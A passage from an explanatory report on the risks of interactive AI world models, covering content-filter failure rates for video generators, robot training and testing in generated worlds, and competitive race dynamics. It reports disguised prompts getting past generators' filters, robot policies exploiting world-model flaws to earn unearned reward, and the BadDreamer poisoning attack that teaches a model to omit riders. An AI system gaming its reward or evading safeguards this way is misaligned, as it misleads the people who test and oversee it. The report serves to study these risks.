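The clearest published failure rates come from finished clips. Potter and colleagues gave seven video generators 780 prompts covering 13 categories of risk. Some prompts requested harmful content directly, while others looked harmless but had a harmful purpose. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged ten frames from each clip.

| Generator | Weights | Direct requests not refused | Disguised requests not refused | Harmful results, average |
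|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Reel | Closed | 19% | 54% | 10% |
| Luma | Closed | 58% | 92% | 17% |
| VideoCrafter2 | Open | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| OpenSora 1.2 | Open | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | Open | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| CogVideoX-5B | Open | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Pika | Closed | 95% | 100% | 40% |

Disguised requests got past the closed systems more often than direct ones, which is a bad sign for live worlds, where a prompt's meaning depends heavily on the scene. They generally produced fewer harmful clips, except on Nova Reel, where harmful results rose from 8 to 11 per cent. Potter and colleagues attribute the general drop to the generators' limited abilities, so better models may lose this accidental protection.

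Newer generators may do better than these seven, which are all at least a year old. Nova Reel, which had the lowest rates, is an Amazon product, and two of the paper's authors worked at Amazon. Ten still frames may also be too few to reveal rapid flashing. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 86 per cent of the time. The 14 per cent disagreement includes both false alarms and misses, but it suggests that the 0.1 per cent error rate assumed earlier is optimistic. If the rate were 1 per cent and errors were independent, checking once a second would interrupt about 70 per cent of harmless two-minute sessions.

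*SafeGen-Bench* (2026) is closer to an interactive world in one respect, because it tests video generated from an image and text together, as many such worlds are. It covers five models and separate guardrails for text and images, and its results suggest a trade-off between video quality and safety. But the models it tests still produce clips. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, finds that only a few papers explore ways to make video models safer, and that the methods lag far behind those for language models.

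Runway's test of its own filters is still the most direct evidence for live video, but without a failure rate it can't be compared with the figures for clips.

### Possible remedies

The company could regain some of the time lost to live generation by holding each frame for half a second and displaying it only after the check. For Genie 4, this would raise the response time from 0.2–0.5 seconds to 0.7–1.0 seconds, which would be very frustrating for someone steering a car. An audience watching a stream of the session probably wouldn't mind. A company could also hold frames only after a mid-session prompt, when the user already expects a pause. That would help with sudden changes to the scene, but not with whatever the player finds by walking around a corner.

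Judging the whole session would help with the player who follows a woman from street to street, but it requires a checker that keeps track of what happened earlier, which is expensive. Google bills Genie 4's video at 240 tokens (the units in which AI models process data) a frame, so two minutes is about 691,000 tokens. Checking one frame a second would reduce that to 28,800 but leave the blind spots described above. The verdict may also come near the end of the session, when it is more useful for suspending an account than for protecting the person watching.

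Genie 4 already uses a second model, Gemini, to monitor the scene. In the account Deutscher quotes, Gemini's stated purpose is to carry out the user's instructions. Any safety role, current or potential, is only an inference. If Gemini had such a role, it might steer the scene instead of stopping it, for example by keeping a door shut, and a false alarm would then disrupt the user much less than cutting the stream. But a model that is good at checking whether a robot arm has picked up a cup may be poor at recognising abuse, and it might miss the same cases as other checkers built on Gemini.

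To save computing, a company can run a slower checker only when a fast one raises an alarm. If the fast checker raises a false alarm in 11 per cent of harmless sessions and the slower one wrongly confirms a twentieth of those, the company interrupts about 0.6 per cent of harmless sessions. The reduction is smaller if the same scenes mislead both checkers. The second check also takes time, so the company still has to decide whether to blur the picture while it waits.

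Giving users narrower controls reduces what developers have to check. Google left mid-session prompts out of Project Genie at launch and capped sessions at 60 seconds, and Genie 4 doesn't accept live audio or video from the user. Google hasn't given safety as the reason for any of these limits, but each one removes something that could go wrong. A developer could go further and replace free text with a menu of tested actions. This would block many bad requests, but it would also remove the open-endedness that attracts people to these models. Testing every sequence of actions would still be impossible, since a menu of 20 actions allows about ten trillion sequences of ten.

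### Why open weights remove most of these controls

Most of these safeguards are programs that run separately from the model on the developer's servers. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the prompt filter, the output check, the account system or any watermark added after generation. The developer can include safety software with the download and forbid its removal in the licence, but it can't see what happens on someone else's computer.

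Filtering the training data is the main exception, because its effects are in the weights. People can still weaken that protection by training the model further on footage that the developer left out.

None of the four open generators that Potter and colleagues tested refused any request. A service built on an open model can still have safeguards, since a game company can run LingBot-World on its own servers with whatever checks it likes. Pika, a closed system, produced harmful clips more often than any of the open ones. But Pika's owner can add a better filter for all its users, while Robbyant can't do this for copies of LingBot-World that people have already downloaded.

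## When agents and robots learn or are tested in a generated world

The harms described so far reach people through what they see and hear. A world model's mistakes can also harm people who never use one, through a robot or self-driving car that learned its behaviour or passed its tests in a generated world. Content filters don't catch these mistakes, because a scene in which a robot moves through a space that should contain an obstacle has nothing offensive in it.

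Google DeepMind has long promoted its models for this purpose. The summary of *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk at the AI research conference NeurIPS, presents Genie 3 as a way to train agents in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments".

### Three uses

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, distinguishes three ways of using a world model to make decisions.

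A robot can use a world model to plan while it works. It predicts the results of several sequences of actions and carries out the one that scores best. Planners often use an internal world model, whose compressed predictions nobody sees, but they can also use one that generates video. A wrong prediction can lead to a wrong action within moments.

A robot can also learn in a generated world. The program that chooses its actions, called a policy, practises there and receives a reward when it succeeds. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, describes LUMOS, a system that practises skills inside a learned model and then controls a real robot without further tuning. A policy trained this way may not need the world model once deployed, but it keeps any errors it learned from the model.

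Finally, developers can use the model to test a policy that already exists. A mistake in the generated world then gives people a false reason to trust the robot. Wang and colleagues write that the value of the test depends on whether the simulated conditions cover the real ones, and on how independent the simulator is of the system being tested. If the simulator and the system learned from the same footage, they may have the same gaps.

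### How a lost obstacle becomes a collision

Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle it can't currently see, and they divide its decisions into six stages. Some invented details make the example easier to follow. Suppose the robot works in a warehouse and someone has left a toolbox on the floor behind a pallet.

1. **Data and observations.** The robot's camera recorded the toolbox a few seconds ago, but the pallet now blocks the view.
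2. **State and memory.** The model's record of the scene loses the toolbox. In a model that generates frame by frame, this could happen when the frames that showed it drop out of the rolling window.
3. **Dynamics and imagination.** The model predicts what the robot would meet on each route. Behind the pallet it generates an empty floor.
4. **Evaluation and planning.** The planner compares six seconds behind the pallet with nine seconds around it, and chooses the shorter route. Given the prediction, this is the right choice.
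5. **Action and control.** The robot rounds the pallet at 1.5 metres a second and detects the toolbox 40 centimetres ahead. It takes 0.3 seconds to start braking, by which time it would have travelled 45 centimetres, so it hits the toolbox at full speed.
6. **Feedback and update.** The robot's log of the event becomes training data for the next version of the model.

The last stage can correct the fault or make it worse. Suppose an emergency system had swerved around the toolbox in time, but the log paired the safe result with the planner's original command, "straight ahead". The model would then learn that driving straight ahead was safe. Wang and colleagues therefore insist on separating the action the planner proposed from the one the robot carried out.

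The same fault would matter in the other two uses, training and testing. A policy trained in a world where hidden objects vanish could learn to cut corners, and a robot that already cuts corners could pass its test there.

Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information goes wrong, which here is memory. A delayed camera image or a slow brake could cause an identical crash, so investigators would need records of the model's memory, predictions and recommendations to trace the failure to memory.

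Such records are rare in the research too. The survey cites studies, often in simulation, of most of the individual steps from a prediction to a physical consequence, but few that follow an error through all of them. The memory studies it cites don't measure how often a forgotten object leads to harm in a working system. There is also little evidence on whether a robot stays safe through repeated updates. The toolbox collision is plausible, but its frequency is unknown.

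### Why optimisation finds the model's mistakes

A model with occasional errors can cause frequent accidents, because a planner picks the route that looks best in the model. Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible routes and the model wrongly shows one dangerous route as the fastest. A planner that compares every route would take the dangerous one every time, whereas a robot choosing at random would take it about once in 1,000 trips.

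This happens even if the model's errors average out to zero. Suppose 1,000 routes are equally good, and the model's score for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the route with the highest score, which will be about 3.2σ too high on average. With 100 routes it would be about 2.5σ too high, and with ten about 1.5σ. So the more routes the planner compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one it picks.

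Training has a similar effect, because it reinforces whatever earns a high reward in the model. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes training a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to pick up a box. The policy exploited a flaw in the world model that made the box teleport into the robot's grasp when the hand moved into a lifting pose. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and used recordings of the results to correct the model. This is a reasonable repair when the worst result is a missed box, but researchers could not collect data this way with a car that had learned to drive through pedestrians.

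*PlayWorld* (2026) reports the same problem in several comparison runs, where robot policies learned actions that were poor or nonsensical in reality but earned high rewards in the model. It recommends stopping training early, based on trials with a real robot, or keeping the policy close to its original behaviour.

There is also a mathematical result. Write J_T(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect in the real environment T, counting later rewards for less, and J_T′(π) for its expected reward in the model T′. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the model as exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

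J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In the warehouse, π might take the robot around the pallet and π′ might take it behind, with π scoring higher in reality but π′ scoring higher in the model. The paper proves that, over large sets of policies, such a reversal is essentially unavoidable unless the policies rank the same in the model as in reality, or all score the same in one of the two. Limiting the robot to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either.

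The theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists. The pair could differ by a trivial amount of reward, and training might never find it. Under a relaxed definition, the paper derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead a system can plan while avoiding exploitation. This fits the practical advice to keep imagined runs short, though a short run can miss a danger that develops later.

Developers can also penalise plans when the model's predictions are uncertain. *HaWMPO* (2026) proposes a second model that gives generated scenes a hallucination score, which reduces their influence on training. But a model can assign low uncertainty to a wrong prediction, and Wang and colleagues cite cases in which uncertainty estimates were too unreliable to guide a policy. Too large a penalty can also stop a robot from doing anything useful.

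### Realistic pictures and missing accidents

A generated image can be almost entirely correct and still cause a robot to crash because it leaves out one obstacle. At 720p, an obstacle 30 pixels wide and 30 high covers about 0.1 per cent of the picture, so a model could omit it and get 99.9 per cent of the pixels right.

Generated worlds can omit events as well as objects. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video generators predict accidents. Its 909 cases are set in homes, laboratories and factories, and draw on 88 sources such as accident reports and safety manuals. Each case has a starting image and an instruction for a robot, such as dropping frozen shrimp into hot oil, but the instruction doesn't mention the result. The ice can turn to steam so quickly that burning oil sprays out of the pot, but several models showed ordinary cooking.

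The team collected eight videos per case from each of six systems. Three trained annotators scored every video without knowing which system had made it, and each system's best video for a case counted. To succeed, a video had to preserve the dangerous starting conditions, show the robot performing the action, and then show the right kind of accident at about the right severity.

| System | Scene and action correct, out of 909 | Accident also correct, share of those | Accident also correct, share of all cases |
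|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 515 | 23.5% | 13.3% |
| Sora 2 | 387 | 17.3% | 7.4% |
| Wan2.5 | 330 | 0% | 0% |
| SkyReels-V2 | 283 | 0% | 0% |
| WoW | 242 | 0% | 0% |
| HunyuanVideo | 229 | 0% | 0% |

These figures are generous because they use the best of eight attempts. Across all eight, Veo's success rate after a correct scene and action falls from 23.5 to 14.7 per cent. However, when Veo got the scene and action right, its best video showed at least some sign of the expected accident in 70 per cent of cases.

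When Lai and colleagues added the outcome to the instruction in 200 cases, every system depicted it at least 84 per cent of the time. So the systems can depict most of these accidents but have trouble producing them unprompted, and the researchers couldn't determine why. The models may have learned the physics poorly, or their safety training may steer them away from injuries and fires. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google filters unsafe content out of Veo's training footage. If the filter removes burns and explosions, it could protect viewers but make the model a worse simulator. That would put the two families of safety concerns in direct conflict, though this is conjecture.

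Most of ICAT's cases come from safety guidance instead of recorded accidents, and dangerous actions don't always cause accidents. When experts audited 300 cases, 251 passed all three checks. Some clips may also have ended before the accident could begin. The most important limit is that ICAT tests generators of short clips, so it doesn't measure Genie 4 or whether any robot behaved worse after training on such videos. Even so, the clips left out consequences often enough to give good reason not to treat a harmless-looking prediction as proof that an action is safe.

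### Simulation as safety evidence

In a generated world, developers can test whether a robot would cut a person's hand without putting anyone at risk. Shlomi Fruchter of Google DeepMind told Engadget that Genie 3 could teach a self-driving car to avoid a pedestrian who steps in front of it, though he added that much else has to happen before real-world deployment. His colleague Jack Parker-Holder said that developers wouldn't use Genie as their only training environment, but he argued that "it's still good to know" if an agent acts unsafely in an imperfect simulation.

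The best evidence for Parker-Holder's argument comes from Choromanski and colleagues, who work on robotics at his own company, Google DeepMind. They adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show, then edited hazards into the scenes. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

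The simulator also ranked eight versions of the robot's policy in roughly the same order as real trials did across five tasks. The whole project used more than 1,600 real trials. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports an even closer match for its simulator, with a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real results.

Simulated success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be inaccurate. If four robots succeed 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time and the simulator predicts 30, 35, 40 and 45 per cent, the correlation is a perfect 1. *Robotic Video World Models* likewise finds the rankings useful even where predicted and real success rates differ. Choromanski and colleagues' simulator underestimated success, and in one run an object appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling something else. These tests also mostly measured whether robots completed ordinary tasks,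 so a simulator could rank robots perfectly on packing a lunch bag and still miss the rare movement that injures someone.

When a robot fails in simulation, developers have a specific behaviour to check, and they can discard the failure if it turns out to be a glitch. A pass is harder to interpret, because the robot may be safe or the model may have left out the danger.

ICAT paired risky actions with nearly identical safe ones, such as adding frozen food to oil and adding thawed food. In the 68 pairs where Veo 3.1 got both scenes and actions right, it showed an accident in 23.5 per cent of the risky versions and 2.9 per cent of the safe ones. If a developer initially thinks an action has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, seeing an accident in Veo's video should raise that estimate to about 47 per cent, but seeing none should lower it only to about 8 per cent. The sample is small and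 a simulator built for robots might do much better, but a pass from Veo would be very weak evidence that an action is safe. Repeating the test wouldn't help much if the model omits the same danger each time.

### The Waymo World Model

The main commercial example is Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo (2026) announced in February that it had adapted Genie 3 to simulate what its cars' cameras and lidar would detect. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Because Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, Waymo had to train it further to produce lidar data.

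Engineers can change the weather with a text instruction, rearrange the road and other traffic, or replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant and a vehicle driving the wrong way. The company can also convert dashcam footage into a simulation of what its own sensors would have recorded. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo expects the technology to help it expand into more markets.

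Waymo describes the simulations as highly realistic in its announcement, but gives no figures for how closely they match real drives. It doesn't report, for example, how far the generated lidar distances are from real ones, or how often a simulated near miss ends as the recorded one did. Choromanski and colleagues cite two Waymo papers, from 2023 and 2025, on how the company judges whether its cars are safe enough, but both predate the announcement of this model. Waymo may well have tested the model thoroughly, but outsiders can't check that from the announcement.

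The model is also hardest to validate in the situations where it is most useful. Waymo can compare a simulated rainy street with thousands of recordings, but it promotes the model for situations its fleet has never observed. The "what if" drives have a similar problem. Waymo says it can use them to test whether a car that yielded could safely have driven more confidently. The recording shows only how other drivers reacted to a car that yielded, so the model has to generate their reactions to one that didn't. If the simulated drivers brake too readily, the bolder choice will look safer than it is.

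These concerns don't show that Waymo's cars are unsafe. The cars had driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously by February, and Waymo calls simulation one of three pillars of its approach to safety. Simulating an encounter with an elephant can reveal a fault that no test track would. The risk would come from treating a successful drive past a simulated elephant as equivalent to one on a real road.

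### Which risks depend on public release

Most of the risks in this section don't depend on public release. Waymo could use its model in the same way if Google had never let customers try Genie, and pedestrians would still be exposed to the model's mistakes. Limiting access to trusted testers can protect users from disturbing scenes, but it doesn't protect those pedestrians. The important decision for these risks is when to put the robot or car among people.

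Public release affects who can train robots this way. A small company with no test track or safety team could train a delivery robot in a generated world and skip real-world trials. At Genie 4's reported price, 1,000 hours of practice would cost about $363,000. Such a company would therefore probably prefer an open-weight model, whose developer couldn't intervene.

Releasing models also gives attackers more opportunities. Wang and colleagues describe an attack called BadDreamer, which adds a rider to training footage but leaves the rider out of the frames that follow. A model trained on this footage learns to leave a visible rider out of its predictions. An attacker could target a company's private training data or publish an altered copy of an open model for robotics companies to download.

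But public access also lets outsiders find faults. Lai and colleagues could test six systems because they could download three and send requests to the others. The downloaded models never refused a request, but Sora 2 refused 42 per cent, and the team had to reword the instructions for 214 cases. They could not have run the same test on a simulator that a car company keeps private.

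## The argument that competition rewards the riskiest deployer

Within a day of Google's announcement of Genie 3 in August 2025, commentators were urging the company to hurry. TBPN Digest's *Google's Genie 3 world model* (2025) states that "the company that takes the most risk and moves fastest wins." The digest is a written summary of a live technology show, so the speakers may not have used those exact words. Its main example is ChatGPT, which Google answered with comparable technology three months later, too late in the digest's view.

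A few days later, TBPN Digest's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is the next Studio Ghibli moment for AI* (2025) warned that Google's attention to safety and cost was leaving a gap for Decart and World Labs. It predicted that the companies that moved fastest would dominate the market, provided they also solved computing costs. Both digests present OpenAI as the example to follow. OpenAI has since bought the show, as OpenAI's *On the air with AI* mentions, but the sale came too late to explain the digests' opinion.

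Writers have made similar arguments about AI in general for years. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes teams that take socially irresponsible risks to beat a competitor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers who abandon safety "may get to ASI [artificial superintelligence] first". Explorable worlds are a much more limited product, and the case for applying the argument to them comes from commentary like TBPN's, which offers no formal model or data.

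### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that taking risks brings a deployer some benefit. This is almost certainly true, since even a badly received launch attracts attention.

A stronger version of the argument is that risk-taking beats caution on average. Testing it would mean counting the risk-takers that failed, including small, forgotten companies, and subtracting their losses. TBPN Digest goes further and says that the most aggressive deployer wins. A single market in which a more careful company won would refute that as a general rule.

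Academic authors tend to claim less. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. This could happen even if the least careful company never won, because all the companies might cut back by the same amount. Stronger versions of the argument can also influence companies without being true, since a company may rush because its board believes the boldest rival will win.

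### Kinds of risk and kinds of reward

TBPN Digest conflates speed with risk, but a company can be early without being careless. A company can take risks by releasing before its rivals, releasing to more people, testing less, filtering less, or publishing the model's weights. It might hope to gain users, revenue, data, talent or investment, and each kind of risk is better suited to gaining some of these than others.

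An early release is most likely to attract users and investors, because for a while no competitor has anything to show. A wide release brings in revenue and information about how people use the product, but it is expensive because every minute of a live world occupies costly chips. The second TBPN digest reports that Google's executives gave overloaded chips and cost as reasons for holding Genie 3 back. Some of what looks like caution may therefore be an effort to save money.

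Users may also produce valuable training data. A company that runs a live world can record every key press with the frame that followed, whereas the footage used to train the first Genie had no record of key presses. But the model generates those frames, and they include its errors, so the recordings are less useful than footage of real places or games. No developer has published a figure for their value.

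Skipping tests saves time and money but doesn't attract users by itself. Weak filters do attract some users, such as those who want to play as Mario, but may also lead to legal action from Nintendo. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up fees and most usage data, but gains outside developers' work and a reputation that may help it recruit. A company that benefits from releasing early may therefore not benefit from weak filters.

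### Two firms deciding when to release

Competition pushes a whole industry towards risk only if four premises hold, at least roughly. Companies must gain an advantage by releasing earlier or with looser safeguards, and keep enough of that advantage to make the risk worthwhile. Much of the harm must fall on other people, and rivals must respond by loosening their own policies.

Suppose two firms, A and B, each have a world model that needs a few more months of safety work. If both release early or both wait, they split the market and earn 5 each. If only one releases early, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Each early release causes harm of 6, and the firm responsible bears a share s of that harm through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers.

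| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 8 − 6s |
| A releases early | A gets 8 − 6s, B gets 2 | A gets 5 − 6s, B gets 5 − 6s |

If A expects B to wait, A does better by releasing early when 8 − 6s is more than 5, which means s is below one half. If A expects B to release early, A does better by also releasing early when 5 − 6s is more than 2, which again means s is below one half. So a firm that bears less than half of the harm it causes does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does.

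The head-start gain here is 3, the difference between 8 and 5 or between 5 and 2. Write g for that gain and H for the harm. Early release then pays whenever:

sH < g

B reasons in the same way, so both release early. If s is one quarter, each earns 3.5, although they would have earned 5 each by waiting. Neither gains an advantage in the market, because the other also released early, but each still bears 1.5 of the 12 units of harm. People outside the firms bear the other 9.

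If s is zero, each firm earns 5 whether or not they agree to wait, and only outsiders lose. An agreement to wait is worth 1.5 to each firm when s is one quarter, but only 0.3 when s is one twentieth. Firms that escape nearly all the harm therefore have little reason to negotiate such an agreement, even though outsiders need it most then.

The example treats the release as a single decision and assumes that waiting has no downside and that a few more months of work remove the harm completely. Relaxing these assumptions can change the answer.

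### Gaining ground and keeping it

Askell and colleagues list the usual advantages of going first. A company can patent or conceal its inventions, make it inconvenient for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do. TBPN Digest adds that nobody yet knows what explorable worlds are good for, and that Google can find out only by releasing one to millions of people.

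A company that goes second has advantages too. It can copy what worked, avoid what didn't, and wait until the law is clearer. Askell and colleagues accept that these advantages often outweigh the benefits of going first, and they describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. In the two-firm example, if B can copy A's product within weeks and win back most of its customers, the gain from a head start might fall from 3 to 1. Early release would then benefit a firm only if it bore less than one sixth of the harm.

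How long an early lead lasts probably depends on the customer. Someone who spends two minutes in a Genie 4 world can easily try Runway's model next. A game studio that has built its product around one company's programming interface would find it harder to switch. TBPN Digest expects a lead in the consumer market to be easier to defend, because users could share links to their worlds and draw in friends. It thinks a lead in robot training would erode more easily, since competitors could train their own models and sell them to other robotics companies.

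World models have no obvious finish line, although much writing about AI races assumes one. Askell and colleagues call a race without a finish line a perpetual race, in which companies keep spending to stay ahead. They cite economic research suggesting that such races tend to produce one dominant leader, and that a leader far ahead of its rivals has less reason to trade safety for speed. If so, a lasting early lead could reduce the pressure later, at least on the company that holds it.

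### Who bears the harm

Many of the people a world model could harm aren't its customers. A grandmother deceived by a live imitation of her grandson has no contract with the company that generated his face. Pedestrians don't choose the simulator used to train a delivery robot. Askell and colleagues also point to harms too diffuse to assign easily to one company, such as a general loss of trust in online sources. Fake footage of real streets could cause this kind of harm.

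The obvious objection is that a developer that harms other people loses trust. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this in a model of repeated competition. Teams divide the market in proportion to their speed, but customers may discover that a team has ignored safety and refuse its product, leaving it with no benefit. If a careless team worked 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, it would take 60 per cent of the market, compared with 50 per cent if both were careful. Leaving aside the cost of safety work, the careless team would do worse on average than if it had been careful once the chance of discovery exceeded one in six.

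This model assumes a severe penalty, so a one-in-six chance is more demanding than it sounds. Real customers don't usually abandon a product completely, and they may never learn what went wrong in someone else's private session. Ordinary customers also can't inspect a neural network, as Askell and colleagues observe of AI in general. Reputation probably works best against faults that are easy to see and share, such as a copied game character.

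A company may also take risks when the harm would fall entirely on itself. *To regulate or not* (2019) examines when developers will cut corners, using a baseline model in which the developer that does so bears the risk of disaster. The inequality above shows why a developer might accept that risk. If an early release caused harm of only 2, a firm that bore all of it would still gain 3 and come out ahead. Pushing harm onto outsiders strengthens the incentive to take risks, but a large enough prize can create that incentive on its own.

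### How rivals respond

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers experimental evidence on whether people loosen their standards when a rival does. Participants played in pairs for at least five rounds. After the fifth, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Choosing Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback, and the risk grew with the proportion of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

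In the fullest statistical models, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round raised the odds that a player would choose Unsafe by a factor of about 1.8 or 1.9. A rival's Safe choice made players more likely to switch to Safe, so imitation could also make play safer. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

These results come from an exploratory analysis of 338 people, done after the researchers' registered predictions failed. They had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict Unsafe choices either.

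The game's rules made Unsafe faster, so the fact that winners tended to choose it more often than losers doesn't show that TBPN Digest is right. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game, notes that Unsafe beats Safe in any single round whatever the other player does. The experiment can show how people behave when carelessness is faster, but not that carelessness makes a real company faster or that companies would behave like two strangers playing for points.

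Google DeepMind's history is weak evidence that companies react similarly. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google's Genie 3 Is What Science Fiction Looks Like* (2025) quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that he would have preferred to leave AI in the laboratory, and blames competition for forcing him out of it. Google has also sped up its releases of world models. Genie 3 went on sale nearly six months after it was announced, while Genie 4, whose announcement Gangwar covered on October 28, 2026, took about a month at most. Competition could explain the change, but so could experience, because Google had already run Genie 3 in public for most of a year.

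### Early release as a way of learning

The best argument for releasing early rests on that second explanation. Supporters of iterative deployment, which means releasing a product in small steps and correcting it after each one, argue that laboratories can't imagine everything users will try, and that a limited release exposes problems while few people can be hurt. Google DeepMind (2025) took this approach with its first testers of Genie 3. In a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, Parker-Holder said a broader release would require much more work, and he put responsible development first.

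A firm may not be able to make its product harmless by waiting. Suppose it works in private for six months and still releases a product that causes 4 units of harm, because its staff never thought to try imitating a Nintendo game. If a small preview would have caused 0.5 units of harm and reduced the later harm to 1, the total would have been 1.5, and releasing something earlier would have been safer.

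A preview is much better at revealing common faults than rare ones. If a harmful scene appears once in every 10,000 sessions, a trial of 1,000 sessions has less than a 10 per cent chance of producing it. A million public sessions would produce it about 100 times. The developer would learn more from the public release, but only by exposing many more people to the harmful scene.

The developer also has to notice the problem, fix it, and be able to withdraw the product if the fix fails. Google met these conditions with the Mario imitations in Project Genie, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't withdraw the model. A small preview can also start the race it was meant to make safer. Genie 3 went to a handful of testers, and a day later TBPN Digest urged Google to release it to millions.

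### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the classic mathematical treatment of safety in an AI race. It models n teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, q, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − q finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability q and causes a disaster with probability 1 − q.

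A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers losing as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all teams have chosen the same q, and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth q × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those victories are now more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

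q = μ / (en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), which falls to zero once μ reaches en. A larger μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than skimping on safety. More teams (n) or more enmity (e) makes the race more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for two other cases, one in which teams know only their own capability and one in which they know everybody's. With enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas produce these chances of disaster:

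| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

The authors were surprised to find that more information can increase the danger. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has no particular reason to do so. When enmity and μ are both low, however, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

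Adding teams usually increases the danger, but in the table five teams are safer than two when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. More recent work still tends to treat crowded industries as a problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

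In all three cases of this model, the most capable team finishes first. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is also at least as careful as every other team, because more capable teams can take more precautions and still compete. The model implies that competition makes the race more dangerous for everybody but does not make the most reckless team win, although people often take it as support for the idea that recklessness wins.

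The model's assumptions also fit explorable worlds poorly. Genie 4 and GWM Worlds 2 can both find customers, so there is no single prize, and a disturbing scene in one doesn't destroy the value of the other. The model's more useful result is that two developers have more reason to cut corners when they know they are nearly level than when they are far apart or poorly informed.

### When one mistaken deployer is enough

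A harmful release can happen even if nobody is competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for the world, any one of whom can take some action alone. Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and a harmful action goes ahead if even one of them wrongly judges it beneficial.

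Suppose five developers have similar world models and releasing any of them would do more harm than good. Each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging its release safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one releases. In general, for N deployers with an error probability of p:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

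With ten developers, the probability rises to 65 per cent. This can happen even if none of them is greedy or careless and their estimates are unbiased, because the group's decision follows its highest estimate. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the parallel case of auctions, in which the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

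The result depends heavily on the assumption that developers' judgements are independent. Developers read the same research and may run the same tests, so they could all miss the same fault. If their judgements were identical, the chance of a release would be 10 per cent however many developers there were, and they would all release together when they were wrong.

Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is milder when people can undo the action. Google can switch off an app, but an open-weight release is harder to undo. It is closer to their example of Thomas Austin, who brought a few rabbits to Australia in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. The most optimistic developer's judgement may therefore permanently decide whether a model's weights are public.

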